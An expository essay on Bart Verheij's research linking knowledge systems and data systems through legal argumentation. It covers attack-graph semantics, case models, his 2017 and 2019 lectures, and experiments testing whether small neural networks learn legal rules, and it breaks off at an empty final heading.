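# Bart Verheij's case for responsible AI through argumentation

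## Background: knowledge systems, data systems and arguments (1995 to 2016)

Bart Verheij is a Dutch researcher who holds the chair of artificial intelligence and argumentation at the University of Groningen. According to his university profile, he trained as a mathematician in Amsterdam and received his doctorate from Maastricht in 1996 with a dissertation on the formal modelling of argumentation. He is a past president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. His central claim is that a responsible AI system must be able to give reasons for its answers, test those reasons against objections and defend them. He thinks that building such a system requires combining knowledge systems and data systems, which researchers have mostly developed separately. The claim grew out of about twenty years of technical work on the logic of legal argument and is hard to judge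 without knowing that work.

### Two kinds of system

A knowledge system is a program that reasons with facts and rules that people have written down. Verheij uses "data system" to mean a program that learns from examples how to handle a problem. The standard example is a neural network. Its makers feed it many shapes of the capital letter A, for instance, and its internal structure adjusts until it recognises such letters correctly.

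Research on knowledge systems and research on data systems were not always separate. When the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1955, programming a computer was itself new, and researchers tried every approach they could think of. According to Verheij (2018), *Arguments for good artificial intelligence*, the printed text of his inaugural lecture, those who worked on representing knowledge and reasoning with it then gradually drifted away from those who worked on learning. The two groups also came to use different mathematics, with research on knowledge systems often using logic and research on data systems often using probability theory.

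His example of explicit knowledge is a rule of Dutch law. Under Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, a person who commits an unlawful act toward another, one "which can be imputed to him", must repair the damages that the other suffers as a consequence. Think of a phone that falls and breaks through your fault. Written for a computer, the rule has four conditions: IF there are damages AND the act is unlawful AND it is imputable to the person AND there is a causal connection between act and damages, THEN there is a duty to repair. With three-letter abbreviations, and with ∧ for "and", this becomes

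dmg ∧ unl ∧ imp ∧ cau ⇒ dut

A program that contains this rule can answer why you owe money for the phone by listing the four conditions and the facts that meet them. But somebody has to write all of the knowledge down, and one line is not enough. Verheij's fuller diagram of the same doctrine has further rules and exceptions. People have built such systems in narrow fields. Groningen students built knowledge systems for a general practitioner's triage and for classifying poetry, and one system captured the expertise of a herbalist. However, knowledge systems do not learn from data, are hard to scale up and handle images badly. Data systems are often good at these things.

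### Conclusions that new information can overturn

Exceptions are a problem for classical logic, in which a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Lawyers, like everyone else, use defeasible arguments, whose conclusions they accept for now and may withdraw when new information arrives.

In Verheij's alibi example, a witness testifies that the suspect was somewhere else during the crime. The testimony is a reason to believe that the suspect has an alibi, and the alibi is a reason to believe that he is innocent. If nothing else is known, innocence is the sensible conclusion. Then it turns out that the witness is the suspect's partner, which is a reason to think she is lying and so not to believe her about the alibi. The conclusion that he is innocent no longer follows, although no premise has been retracted. Logicians call a system non-monotonic if adding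 a fact can remove a conclusion in this way.

Given the new fact, the testimony no longer supports the alibi, but this does not show that the suspect is guilty, or even that he was at the scene. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of attack an undercutting defeater. His example is an object that looks red under a red lamp. Once you know about the lamp, the object's appearance is no longer a good reason to call it red, although the lamp is not evidence that it has some other colour.

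### Evaluating an attack graph

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring what arguments are about and how their parts fit together, and recording only which argument attacks which. The result is an attack graph, a diagram in which each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. At least in simple cases, this graph is enough to work out which arguments survive.

In a simple example, argument α is that a suspect is innocent because he has an alibi. On its own, α is accepted because nothing attacks it. Argument β, that the alibi witness is the suspect's partner and is probably lying, attacks α. If nothing attacks β, then β is accepted and α is rejected. Argument γ, that the witness and the suspect separated years ago and are not on speaking terms, attacks β. Nothing attacks γ, so γ is accepted and β is rejected. Since β was the only attacker of α, α is accepted again,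 which is called reinstatement.

Dung turned the procedure into definitions, which Verheij restates in *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation* (1996). A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the example, {α} is not admissible, but {α, γ} is, because γ attacks β, which attacks α.

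So far there has been one sensible answer, but cycles of attacks can allow several. If α and β attack each other, admissibility permits accepting α, accepting β, or accepting neither. Choosing which sets count as acceptable outcomes therefore requires a further rule, called a semantics. Dung proposed four in 1995 (complete, grounded, preferred and stable), and Verheij added two in 1996, now called semi-stable and stage. The table gives the outcome of each for two arguments that attack each other and for a cycle of three in which α₁ attacks α₂, α₂ attacks α₃, and α₃ attacks α₁.

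| Semantics | Acceptable sets | Mutual attack | Ring of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Admissible sets that include every argument they defend | empty set, {α}, {β} | empty set |
| Grounded | The smallest complete set | empty set | empty set |
| Preferred | Admissible sets that do not fit inside a larger admissible set | {α}, {β} | empty set |
| Stable | Conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them | {α}, {β} | none exists |
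| Semi-stable | Admissible sets that, together with what they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible | {α}, {β} | empty set |
| Stage | Conflict-free sets that, together with what they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible | {α}, {β} | {α₁}, {α₂}, {α₃} |

Verheij wanted to describe argumentation as a process in which people raise arguments one after another and an argument's status depends on how far the process has got. A stage, in his 1996 paper, is a record of the arguments considered so far, each marked as undefeated or defeated. In the example above, α is undefeated at the first stage, defeated at the second and undefeated again at the third. An undefeated argument needs defending only against attackers that somebody has raised, whereas Dung's admissible sets must be defended against every attacker in the graph. Verheij's approach is closer to a trial, where a judge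 cannot weigh an objection that nobody has made. He arrived at the two new semantics by asking which stages take as many arguments into account as possible.

Differences between semantics can produce odd results. In one of the paper's examples, arguments α and β attack each other, and α also attacks one of three other arguments that attack one another in a ring. Preferred semantics allows two outcomes, one with β accepted and one with α accepted, together with the ring argument whose attacker α defeats. Stable and semi-stable semantics allow only the second. They exclude β because accepting it would leave the ring unresolved, but a judge would be unlikely to reason this way, since no argument in the ring attacks β or has anything to do with it.

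### Eleven semantics and no lawyer

Dung's graphs contain attacks only. Real disputes also contain support, such as the testimony that supports the alibi, and so the next step was to put support and attack into one language. Verheij, in *DEFLOG* (2003), did this with a conditional and a special negation, ×, which marks a statement as defeated. The presumption of innocence, for example, takes two assumptions:

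innocent

proven_guilty ⇒ ×innocent

With only these two assumptions, the suspect counts as innocent. If proven_guilty is added as a third, ×innocent follows and defeats the assumption of innocence. In ordinary logic, the three assumptions would contradict one another. The conditional is itself a statement in the language, so one can also give reasons for or against it. In Pollock's example, the red lamp defeats the conditional "if it looks red, it is red".

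The richer language made it harder to choose a semantics. Taking as many statements as possible into account turned out to give different results from defending what one accepts against every attack, although the two aims sound alike. The paper reports "a plethora of types of stages, with few interrelations". In the inaugural lecture, Verheij counts eleven possible semantics. In 2003 he responded by calling only one of them genuine, a variant of Dung's stable semantics, and treating the others as tools for studying it.

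That did not satisfy him for long. By his own account, he had felt since about 2000 that argumentation needed a different mathematical foundation. In *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, his presidential address to the field's main conference, Verheij (2019) gives as the reason that "no lawyer has to think about" whether the semi-stable or the stage semantics applies. His doctoral supervisor, the legal theorist Jaap Hage, had made a similar complaint years before about "those cloudy formal structures of yours". Hage held that lawyers have only reasons for and against conclusions, and must balance those reasons.

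The remark alone is weaker than it sounds. People speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, and a theory of argument might likewise be correct even if no lawyer has heard of it. The complaint has force because the semantics disagree about which arguments win, and nothing in legal practice seems to settle which semantics is right. When two arguments deadlock in court, the matter is decided by a burden of proof rule, which the law adopts for a purpose.

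Other researchers still work with the list. A survey chapter by Antonis Bikakis and colleagues in the Journal of Applied Logics (2025) describes a "principle-based approach", in which a designer lists the properties, or principles, that an application needs and then picks a semantics that has them. They cite one study that checks eleven semantics against thirteen such principles and another that checks fifteen against eight. The approach is useful to software designers, who have to pick a semantics, but it is less help with Verheij's question of whether the choice corresponds to anything people do when they argue.

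### ArguMed

Verheij also built software on these ideas while at the Maastricht law school: Argue! (1998) and ArguMed (three main versions between 1998 and 2001). Both are argument assistants, which Verheij (2003), in *Artificial argument assistants for defeasible argumentation*, says were meant to guide users in producing arguments, not to replace their reasoning. In the 1999 version, a user enters statements, marks each as an assumption or an open issue, and connects them with reasons. The program then works out which statements are justified and shows those in dark bold type and the unjustified ones in light italics. This version could handle only attacks on the link between a reason and its conclusion. The 2001 version, based on the 2003 logic, accepts reasons for and against any statement, including these links, and every arrow on the screen corresponds to a conditional sentence in the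 logic. It always computes the stable semantics, so users don't have to choose one, but a ring of three attacks has no evaluation.

There is little evidence on whether such tools make people argue better. Verheij's research page at the University of Groningen mentions a qualitative user evaluation of ArguMed and reports a statistically significant improvement on a case-solving task for a later program, ArguGuide. The better evidence is therefore for ArguGuide, which focused more on the content of arguments and less on drawing diagrams of them.

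### Arguments, scenarios and probabilities

Looking for a better foundation, Verheij turned to criminal evidence, where he found three methods in use. The first is to collect and weigh arguments for and against a claim, as with the alibi. The second is to compare scenarios, which are whole stories of what may have happened, by asking how coherent each one is and how well it fits the evidence. A murder story without a motive or a weapon, for example, is incomplete. The third is to calculate probabilities, which DNA evidence has made unavoidable. In *Arguments, Scenarios and Probabilities* (2016), Verheij, Bex and colleagues point out that lawyers and fact-finders have more training in non-probabilistic information, while forensic experts handle probabilities routinely.

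A murder example that Verheij uses in the lecture shows why none of the three is enough. A woman, Mary, is dead, and there are two scenarios. In one, John was cycling, encountered her, molested her and killed her. In the other, a second suspect, whom Verheij labels only "AS", did the same. A DNA trace on the body matches John and not AS, and John has confessed. To handle the trace, Verheij uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected variables with a table of probabilities for each. Before the test, the probability that John left the trace is 1 in 8,001. If he did, a match is certain; if someone else did, the probability of a match is 0.66 × 10⁻²¹. The odds that someone else is the source, given the match, are then

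(8000/8001 × 0.66 × 10⁻²¹) ÷ (1/8001 × 1) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁸

or about five in a billion billion. That settles who left the trace. It does not settle who killed Mary, since the step from the trace to the killing goes through the scenario, and through arguments about whether the confession and the laboratory are reliable.

Verheij and his colleagues therefore tried to connect the methods two at a time. Floris Bex's 2009 dissertation joined arguments to scenarios, with the scenarios running across the page and the arguments for and against each event running up and down. A project that Verheij led from 2012 to 2017 then brought in probabilities. Charlotte Vlek developed a way to build a Bayesian network from competing scenarios and to generate a text that uses those scenarios to explain the network. Sjoerd Timmer wrote an algorithm that extracts arguments and counterarguments from such a network.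 The three methods were still rivals in 2020, when Prakken, Bex and Mackor compared them across six case studies in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*.

Bayesian networks also need many numbers. Even the small network for John's trace needs match probabilities for two impossible cases, one in which both John and someone else are the single source and one in which neither is. The table has 0.5 for both. Courts rarely have figures even for things that can occur. Verheij wanted a formalism in which one could call one possibility more credible than another without saying by how much, and which would still agree with both logic and probability theory. He published it in 2016 as case models, which are finite sets of mutually exclusive possible cases, ranked by preference, against which one can check an argument.

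## The 2017 lecture: good answers, good reasons and good choices

Verheij presented case models to a general audience on 12 September 2017, in his inaugural lecture as professor in Groningen. He began with public worries that automation would change the labour market, that companies and governments were gaining control over people through what they put online, and that engineers might build weapons that decide for themselves when to attack. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wanted humans to stay in command of machines at all times. Leaders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies had just signed an open letter asking for a ban on "killer robots". Verheij proposed a third remedy, developing good AI, by which he meant systems that can hold a critical discussion.

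Verheij said little about "superior" AI, the idea that once machines match people across the board, human intelligence will immediately and permanently fall behind. He said nobody knows whether humans will still have a place then. Researchers enjoy discussing the question at parties, he added, and spend their working days on the hurdles in their own specialism. The hurdle he chose was the gap between knowledge systems and data systems. But the third way depends on the question more than he acknowledges, because discussion is a poor check on a system that wins every argument.

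### Three requirements

In the lecture, Verheij says that good AI must give good answers, have good reasons for them and make good choices. He thinks data systems fall short on all three.

Engineers design a data system to be right as often as possible, and in many fields it is right more often than people are. But it also makes mistakes that almost no person would make. For example, Google tracked Verheij's phone and coloured his journeys on a map according to the means of transport. It correctly showed his daily commute as a bicycle ride and his trip from Groningen to Amsterdam as a train journey, but it showed the trip back as a bicycle ride of 190 kilometres. Verheij wanted to tell the system that people do not cycle from Amsterdam to Groningen in two hours. The system offered no way to enter such a correction, whereas in a knowledge system one could add it as a rule.

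He also could not ask why the system thought he had cycled. The journey had looked slightly more like the bicycle rides in the data than like the train journeys, and the data as a whole supported the answer. He had met the same problem in his own program, Poor Man's Watson, which had no reasons that anyone could inspect. He wrote it in an afternoon on top of Google and Wikipedia and named it after IBM's quiz champion. It could name the founder of the Mothers of Invention who was born in Baltimore (Frank Zappa). The clue "born in 1940" also worked for a while, but then stopped working.

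The third charge is that data systems only describe their data, so bad data leads to bad choices. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay in March 2016 (the lecture says June). Tay learned from its conversations with users, became offensive, and went offline after 16 hours. Verheij also searched Google Images for "mens", Dutch for "human being". His screen showed 36 people. Four were women, and one of these, a drawing, was the only person who was clearly not white. Verheij says one would like to tell such a system to stop insulting people, but only a knowledge system can follow that advice.

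These charges are not equally strong. Google's engineers could have caught the impossible bicycle ride with a simple check on speed, but that check would be written-down knowledge, so the repair is a small version of the combination Verheij asks for. The charge about choices is weaker, because a knowledge system can apply a norm only if somebody has put it into terms the program can use, which is hard to do for "insulting". Verheij says that knowledge systems can meet all three requirements, but he also concedes their weaknesses with learning, scale and images. With those limits, they meet the requirements only in narrow fields whose knowledge people have already written out for them.

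He therefore wants to combine the strengths of both, but admits that researchers do not yet know well how the techniques fit together. He proposes argumentation systems, which can hold a critical discussion in which hypotheses are constructed, tested and evaluated with reasonable arguments. When asked why it gave an answer, such a system would list reasons for and against it, sometimes with alternatives. It would follow norms, take the circumstances into account and object when it had grounds to. People would sometimes lose these discussions, as they do in science and politics. Verheij does not say who decides if the person and the system still disagree after the discussion, which is what human command and prohibition are meant to settle.

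### Case models

Verheij introduces the mathematics with Alfred Hitchcock's film *To Catch a Thief* (1955). The police suspect Robie, a retired burglar, because a series of new thefts resembles his old ones. At first they find his guilt and his innocence equally credible, but his innocence becomes less credible when he escapes. Suspicion moves to a man called Foussard after he falls to his death following a fight on the rooftops. The police then consider that Foussard could not have done the climbing because he had a prosthetic leg. Finally, they catch his daughter in the act and find the jewels where she says they are. The evidence removes some possibilities, changes the ranking of others and prompts the police to think of new ones. The resulting model has seven possible cases, of which one is left at the end. This settles the matter within the model, and doubt can return only if somebody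 thinks of a possibility that the model lacks.

Formally, a case model is a finite set of cases with a ranking. Each case is a sentence of ordinary logic, such as witness ∧ ¬partner ∧ alibi, where ¬ means "not". A case may leave questions open, such as whether the suspect had a motive. No case may contradict itself, no two cases can be true together, and the same case may not appear twice in different words. The ranking must cover every pair of cases and be transitive, but it may contain ties.

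An argument leads from premises φ to a conclusion ψ. The table lists the three grades of argument, and then what can happen when someone adds circumstances χ to the premises of a presumptively valid argument. A case "has" a statement if the case logically implies the statement.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Coherent argument | At least one case has both φ and ψ |
| Presumptively valid argument | Some case with φ and ψ ranks at least as high as every case with φ |
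| Conclusive argument | The argument is coherent, and every case with φ also has ψ |
| Defeating circumstances | The argument from φ ∧ χ to ψ is not presumptively valid |
| Rebutting circumstances | χ is defeating, and the argument from φ ∧ χ to ¬ψ is presumptively valid |
| Undercutting circumstances | χ is defeating but not rebutting |
| Excluding circumstances | χ is defeating, and no case has φ, χ and ψ together |

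Every conclusive argument is presumptively valid, and every presumptively valid argument is coherent.

An invented example, with made-up weights, shows the definitions at work. It returns to the suspect whose alibi depends on one witness.

| Case | Witness testifies | Witness is the partner | Suspect has an alibi | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 0.7 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.2 |
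| C | yes | yes | yes | 0.1 |

The argument "witness, so alibi" is presumptively valid because all three cases have the premise and the highest-ranked case, A, also has the conclusion. It is not conclusive, because B has the premise but not the conclusion. The probability of the conclusion given the premise is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

The witness then turns out to be the suspect's partner, which rules out case A. Of the remaining cases, B ranks higher than C, and in B the suspect has no alibi. "Witness and partner, so alibi" is therefore not presumptively valid, while "witness and partner, so no alibi" is. The new fact is a rebutting circumstance but not an excluding one, because the suspect still has an alibi in C. The probability of an alibi is now 0.1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 1/3.

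In Pollock's sense, the discovery should only undercut the testimony, not count against the alibi. Getting that result requires replacing B and C with a single case that has the witness and the partner but neither the alibi nor its absence. Verheij models a misguided witness this way in *Proof with and without probabilities* (2017). In such a model, an alibi and its absence both have probability 0 given the premises. He notes in the same paper that his numbers behave fully like probabilities only for statements built out of whole cases. This limits the connection to probability theory more than it may seem to. By the definitions, circumstances undercut an argument only if none of the highest-ranked remaining cases settles whether its conclusion holds, or if no case remains. Pollock's kind of attack thus falls outside the part of the formalism that matches probability theory.

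A tie can also support opposite conclusions. If B and C weighed the same, "alibi" and "no alibi" would both be presumptively valid once the partner is known, much as preferred semantics allows two outcomes when two arguments attack each other. Case models remove the choice among eleven semantics, but a burden of proof rule must still settle deadlocks. Arguments from contradictory premises are never coherent in these models, because no consistent case can contain such premises. *Presumptive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Setting* (Frittella, Kozhemiachenko and Verheij, 2023) adapts case models so that one can reason sensibly from them.

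### What the probability threshold requires

In the lecture, Verheij matches each grade of argument to a probability of the conclusion given the premises. For a coherent argument this probability is above 0, and for a conclusive argument it is 1. For a presumptively valid argument, he says, it lies above a threshold, but this holds only under a condition that the lecture does not mention.

The proof is by Verheij, in *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments*, the 2016 paper that introduced the formalism. Let α be the largest number of cases that share a rank. Suppose that each case weighs more than α + 1 times all lower-ranked cases put together. Then, for statements built out of whole cases, an argument from φ to ψ is presumptively valid exactly when

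P(ψ | φ) > 1/(α + 1)

The alibi example has no ties, so α is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. Case A meets the condition because 0.7 is more than twice 0.3, but case B just misses it because 0.2 is exactly twice 0.1. The threshold still works because each case outweighs all the cases below it combined, so the condition is stricter than this example needs.

With other weights, no threshold works. For example, three cases might weigh 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The premises hold in all three, the conclusion holds only in the first, and its opposite holds in the other two. The argument is presumptively valid because the first case ranks highest, yet its conclusion has a probability of only 0.4. The argument for the opposite conclusion is not presumptively valid, but that conclusion has a probability of 0.6, so any threshold low enough to admit the first argument also admits the second.

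Verheij himself suggests such weights in *Proof with and without probabilities*, where he gives four cases about a suspect's guilt the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the first case has no evidence against the suspect. "There is no evidence" is therefore presumptively valid with a probability of 0.4, while "there is evidence" is not, despite its probability of 0.6. Verheij claims no threshold in that paper. He compares single cases, so an argument is presumptively valid if a most probable case among those with the premises also has the conclusion. This version holds for any weights, and he should have used it in the lecture.

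The difference matters for a theory meant to connect with data. The 2016 theorem shows that one can always choose numbers to fit a ranking, but the frequencies in a database are fixed. Comparing single cases also makes the outcome depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the two cases of 0.3 are merged into one case of 0.6, the presumption reverses. Presumptive validity is not enough to convict anyone, because Verheij counts a scenario as beyond reasonable doubt only if the argument from the evidence to it is conclusive. However, a system that gives the presumptively valid answer may give one that is more likely false than true, which is hard to reconcile with the first requirement.

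### Sixteen cases for one legal rule

If the rules of a field hold in some set of cases, perhaps one can treat the cases as data and the rules as knowledge. Verheij's evidence for this idea is a case model of the Dutch unlawful-act rule. *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* (Verheij, 2017) gives the details.

The full doctrine has more parts than the four conditions for a duty to repair damages. An act is unlawful if it violates a right, a statutory duty or the unwritten law on proper social conduct. It is imputable to a person because of fault, a statute or common opinion. The last ground comes from a case in which a driver swerved to avoid a roe deer and hit an oncoming car. The Dutch Supreme Court found that he was not at fault but still held him liable. There are also two exceptions. A violation of a right or a statutory duty is not unlawful if there is a ground of justification,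 such as an order from a police officer. And there is no duty to repair damages if the violated statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. For example, a dentist who loses income to an unlicensed competitor cannot recover it on the basis of the missing licence, because licensing rules are meant to protect patients, not other dentists.

Sixteen cases are enough to make all of this valid.

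| Cases | Situation | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No damages | left open |
| 2 | Damages, but no unlawful act | no |
| 3 | Unlawful act, but not imputable | no |
| 4 | Imputable act, but it did not cause the damages | no |
| 5 to 13 | All four conditions hold; one case for each pairing of a kind of unlawfulness with a ground for imputing | yes |
| 14 and 15 | Violation of a right or a statutory duty, with a justification | no |
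| 16 | The violated statute was not meant to prevent such damages | no |

Cases 1 to 4 rank highest, in that order, followed by cases 5 to 13, which are tied, and then cases 14 to 16, also tied. The ranking handles exceptions by placing them low. A right is violated in cases 5, 6, 7 and 14. The first three rank above case 14, and in them the act is unlawful, so the argument from a violated right to unlawfulness is presumptively valid. If there is also a justification, only case 14 remains, where the act is not unlawful, so the justification rebuts the argument.

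Some arguments that are not in the Civil Code are also valid in the model. Cases 5, 6 and 7 all have damages, so "violated right, so damages" is presumptively valid, although the Code treats damages as a separate condition. For the same reason, "violated right, so duty to repair" is valid. Verheij notes this result and adds that the argument consists of two valid steps, from violated right to unlawful act and from unlawful act to duty. But the second step is not valid by his own table, because the highest-ranked case with an unlawful act is case 3, which has no duty.

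People know the law, so they could probably repair these slips by hand, but a program that had only the sixteen cases could not distinguish the law from the by-products.

### From cases back to rules

Seeing the cases as data for learning and the rules that hold in them as the knowledge is a big step, although Verheij writes in the lecture that it is "not a big step". In *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, he first lists the rules he wants and then gives a case model in which they hold. This proves that such cases exist, but it does not show that a learner would recover the rules from them. The by-products above are a reason to doubt that it would.

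The sixteen cases also differ from database records. Each describes a type of situation, without errors or irrelevant detail, in terms such as "unlawful" and "imputable" that a court would have to rule on first. The ranking is handmade too. Case 3 ranks above the nine cases of liability so that the question of imputability comes up in the right order, not because such disputes are more common. A program that ranked the cases by how often they occur in court records might well produce a different order, and therefore different rules.

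Verheij is more cautious in his papers than in the lecture. He ends *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* by leaving open whether its ideas can lead to new implementations or useful algorithms. In *Proof with and without probabilities*, he concedes that he has no systematic way to build case models, and that realistic examples may need more cases than one can handle. Other researchers later worked on learning. *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (2022) turns case models into tables of true and false statements that a learning program can use. It concentrates on presumptively valid arguments because these can have exceptions, as human arguments do. Verheij's own group went on to test whether neural networks learn the unlawful-act rule from examples.

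The lecture's closing diagram shows knowledge systems and data systems coming together again as argumentation systems at the point marked 2025 on the timeline, the only date Verheij gives. In the text he says that much research remains before computers and robots are serious partners in a critical discussion.

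## Law as a model for AI, and tests of a network's reasons (2019 to 2024)

On 19 June 2019, Verheij gave his presidential address, "Artificial Intelligence as Law", in Montreal. By then, researchers and governments were asking for AI that was explainable and followed social norms. Verheij told his colleagues that they had been working on such AI since the 1980s, and that the rest of the field should "do AI as we do law".

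### How a court decides

The proposal depends on a view of what courts do. In the simplest view, which legal theorists call the subsumption model, a judge takes the facts, finds the rules that cover them and applies those rules to reach a result. If that were right, a good knowledge system could replace the judge.

Verheij's counterexample dates from 1967. Someone had mounted the words "The Netherlands disarm" on a tower, and a provincial regulation protected the landscape against such signs. The Dutch Supreme Court agreed that the sign could count as a violation but found no offence, because the regulation conflicted with the freedom of speech in Article 7 of the constitution and so had no binding force. A programmer could perhaps have anticipated part of this ruling by adding a rule that the constitution prevails over provincial regulations. The harder part was deciding that a sign on a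 tower is speech, which neither text settles. Verheij adds that a court must answer within a reasonable time even when several answers are defensible, and that the right answer can change as society changes.

He therefore describes a legal decision as the construction and testing of a theory. The judges begin with a provisional version of the facts, the relevant rules and the conclusion. During the hearing and the judges' private deliberation, people object to parts of this theory, and the judges revise whatever fails. By the end, the final facts fall under the final rules, so the judgment can read as if it involved only subsumption. Case models can record each version of the theory, but someone still has to think of the next one.

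### From argumentation to critical discussion

In 2017 Verheij had called the systems he wanted argumentation systems. He now called them hybrid critical discussion systems, which construct and evaluate competing positions until they find a good answer. He changed the name partly out of tact, because "argumentation" meant a particular line of research to this audience and he thought some of them would find it too narrow. By "hybrid" he means more than knowledge and data, because he thinks lawyers are always balancing one thing against another, such as general rules against individual cases.

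The comparison with law comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that formal logic had lost touch with how people reason. Toulmin considered logic as a kind of mathematics, technology, psychology and sociology, but preferred to model it on law. Verheij applies the same list to AI, with logic and probability theory as examples of AI as mathematics, and expert systems and machine learning as examples of AI as technology. He takes from Toulmin the idea that reasoning is a debate in which arguments must meet counterarguments and most conclusions are only presumptive. The step from a reason to a conclusion also depends on a rule about the subject matter, which needs support from facts.

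As in 2017, Verheij does not say who ends the discussion if the parties still disagree. In law, a judge has that authority.

### The machine that always answers "guilty"

Verheij asks his audience to imagine a machine with one button. Pressing it always gives the verdict "guilty as charged". According to figures from the Dutch statistics office, this machine would be right in 91 of 100 criminal cases, although it uses no evidence.

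He then compares real prediction programs of the time. In 2017 Katz, Bommarito and Blackman predicted decisions of the US Supreme Court with 70% accuracy. Always guessing the historically most common outcome scored 60%, and using the most common outcome of the past ten years scored 67%. The program's inputs included the judges' identities and the month, which no court could give as reasons. In 2016 Aletras and colleagues reached 79% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in a collection where random guessing scores 50%. Using only the part of the text that describes the facts, they reached 73%. These results predate today's language models and are little guide to what a program can predict now. Verheij objected that such programs produce an outcome without reasons for it, an objection that would apply at any level of accuracy.

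The one-button machine is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gets every acquittal wrong, and anyone who counts convictions and acquittals separately will notice. Showing that accuracy differs from justification requires a system that does well on ordinary tests but still bases its decisions on the wrong conditions.

### Testing one condition at a time

Verheij's group looked for such systems by training small neural networks on decisions generated from known rules. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) then checked which parts of the rules the networks had learned. They use "rationale" to mean the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as a legal rule.

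They started by repeating a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon. In his fictional welfare scheme, people can claim the cost of visiting someone in hospital if they meet six conditions:

- They have reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They have paid four of the last five contributions.
- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
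- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient stays there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Each record contains 12 relevant items and 52 irrelevant ones, and half of the applicants qualify. Bench-Capon's networks classified about 99% of such records correctly. However, the applicants who did not qualify failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network could overlook a condition and still reject nearly all of them. Checking only four of the six conditions was enough to classify 98.95% of the records correctly.

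Steging and colleagues therefore built dedicated test sets. In one, every applicant meets the other five conditions and only age and gender vary, so a network cannot do well without having learned the pension ages. In another, only the type of patient and the distance vary. This resembles unit testing in software, where programmers check one component at a time. The researchers also made tailored training data, in which each rejected applicant fails exactly one condition. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over 50 runs for networks with three hidden layers.

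| Training data | Ordinary test | Age and gender | Patient and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary records | 98.9 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 2,400 tailored records | 94.0 | 83.8 | 74.6 |
| 50,000 ordinary records | 99.8 | 64.5 | 64.2 |
| 50,000 tailored records | 99.0 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Simplified scheme, ordinary records | 99.5 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| Simplified scheme, tailored records | 99.5 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

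A network that ignored distance would score 50% on the last test, and the networks in the first row did no better, but they classified 98.9% of ordinary applicants correctly. Switching to the same amount of tailored data helped more than using twenty times as much ordinary data, although it lowered the score on the ordinary test by about five points. With 50,000 tailored records, the networks also placed the pension ages correctly at 60 and 65, whereas Bench-Capon's networks had placed them at 45 and 50 even after tailored training. In the simplified scheme, which has only the two tested conditions and no irrelevant items, the networks learned both conditions well from either kind of data.

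### The unlawful-act rule as a test

The third experiment is relevant to Verheij's suggestion, in his 2017 lecture, that a program could recover the Dutch unlawful-act rule from cases. The researchers described each case by ten yes-or-no features. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and 112 of them carry a duty to repair damages. They trained some networks on 5,000 records covering all possible cases and others on 500 records covering about 35% of them. The table again shows the scores of networks with three hidden layers, next to the score of a program that always answers "yes".

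| Test set | Always "yes" | Trained on all cases | Trained on 35% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 50.0 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Each possible case once | 10.9 | 99.8 | 96.8 |
| Only unlawfulness varies | 66.7 | 99.7 | 93.0 |
| Only imputability varies | 87.5 | 99.5 | 91.5 |

The middle column means little, since, as the authors note, someone who has every case could simply look up the answer. In the last column, 91.5% on imputability is barely better than always answering "yes". That test set has 128 cases, and in 16 of them nothing makes the act imputable to the person. The authors report that the networks wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of those cases. Their accuracy figure implies a lower rate, because the networks made no mistakes on the other 112:

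(100 − 91.45) ÷ 12.5 ≈ 68%

For networks with two hidden layers, the same calculation gives about 45%. Either way, networks that did very well on the ordinary test often classified people as liable for acts that the law does not impute to them.

The make-up of the training data largely explains this. The 500 records included all 112 cases with a duty but only 250 of the 912 without one. Only 16 of those 912 fail on imputability alone, so the training data would have contained about four of them. The problem therefore seems to be a shortage of relevant examples rather than an inability to learn the rule. Real court records might be more helpful, since people seldom go to court with a claim that fails on four points.

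The networks were very small. The one with three hidden layers for tort law has 551 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have billions. The data were artificial and free of errors, and the method needs an expert who already knows the rule, in which case one could often program the rule directly. The experiments also assume the picture of law that Verheij rejected in 2019, in which a fixed rule produces every answer from settled facts. No record involves a question like whether a sign is speech. The dedicated tests still measure accuracy, though on better-chosen cases. A network that passes them behaves as the rule requires, but it cannot necessarily state or defend the rule.

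The group later took up the problem of clean data. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, notes that legal data sets are usually small and often have missing facts or contradictions. They applied their method under such conditions, though again to generated court cases. The wider project was more ambitious. According to Renooij's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, the researchers wanted protocols through which a user could guide a system towards correct knowledge. The 2021 method is far from that goal, because the expert changes the training data and retrains the network rather than telling the system that it is wrong and why.

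The project also produced a system for legal textual entailment, the task of judging whether a legal text implies a given statement. Utrecht University calls the system neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit rules. Steging defended his dissertation on 1 October 2024. The University of Groningen's *PhD supervision* page lists its title as *Designing responsible artificial intelligence: hybrid approaches for aligning learning and reasoning*.

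### Other ways to explain a decision

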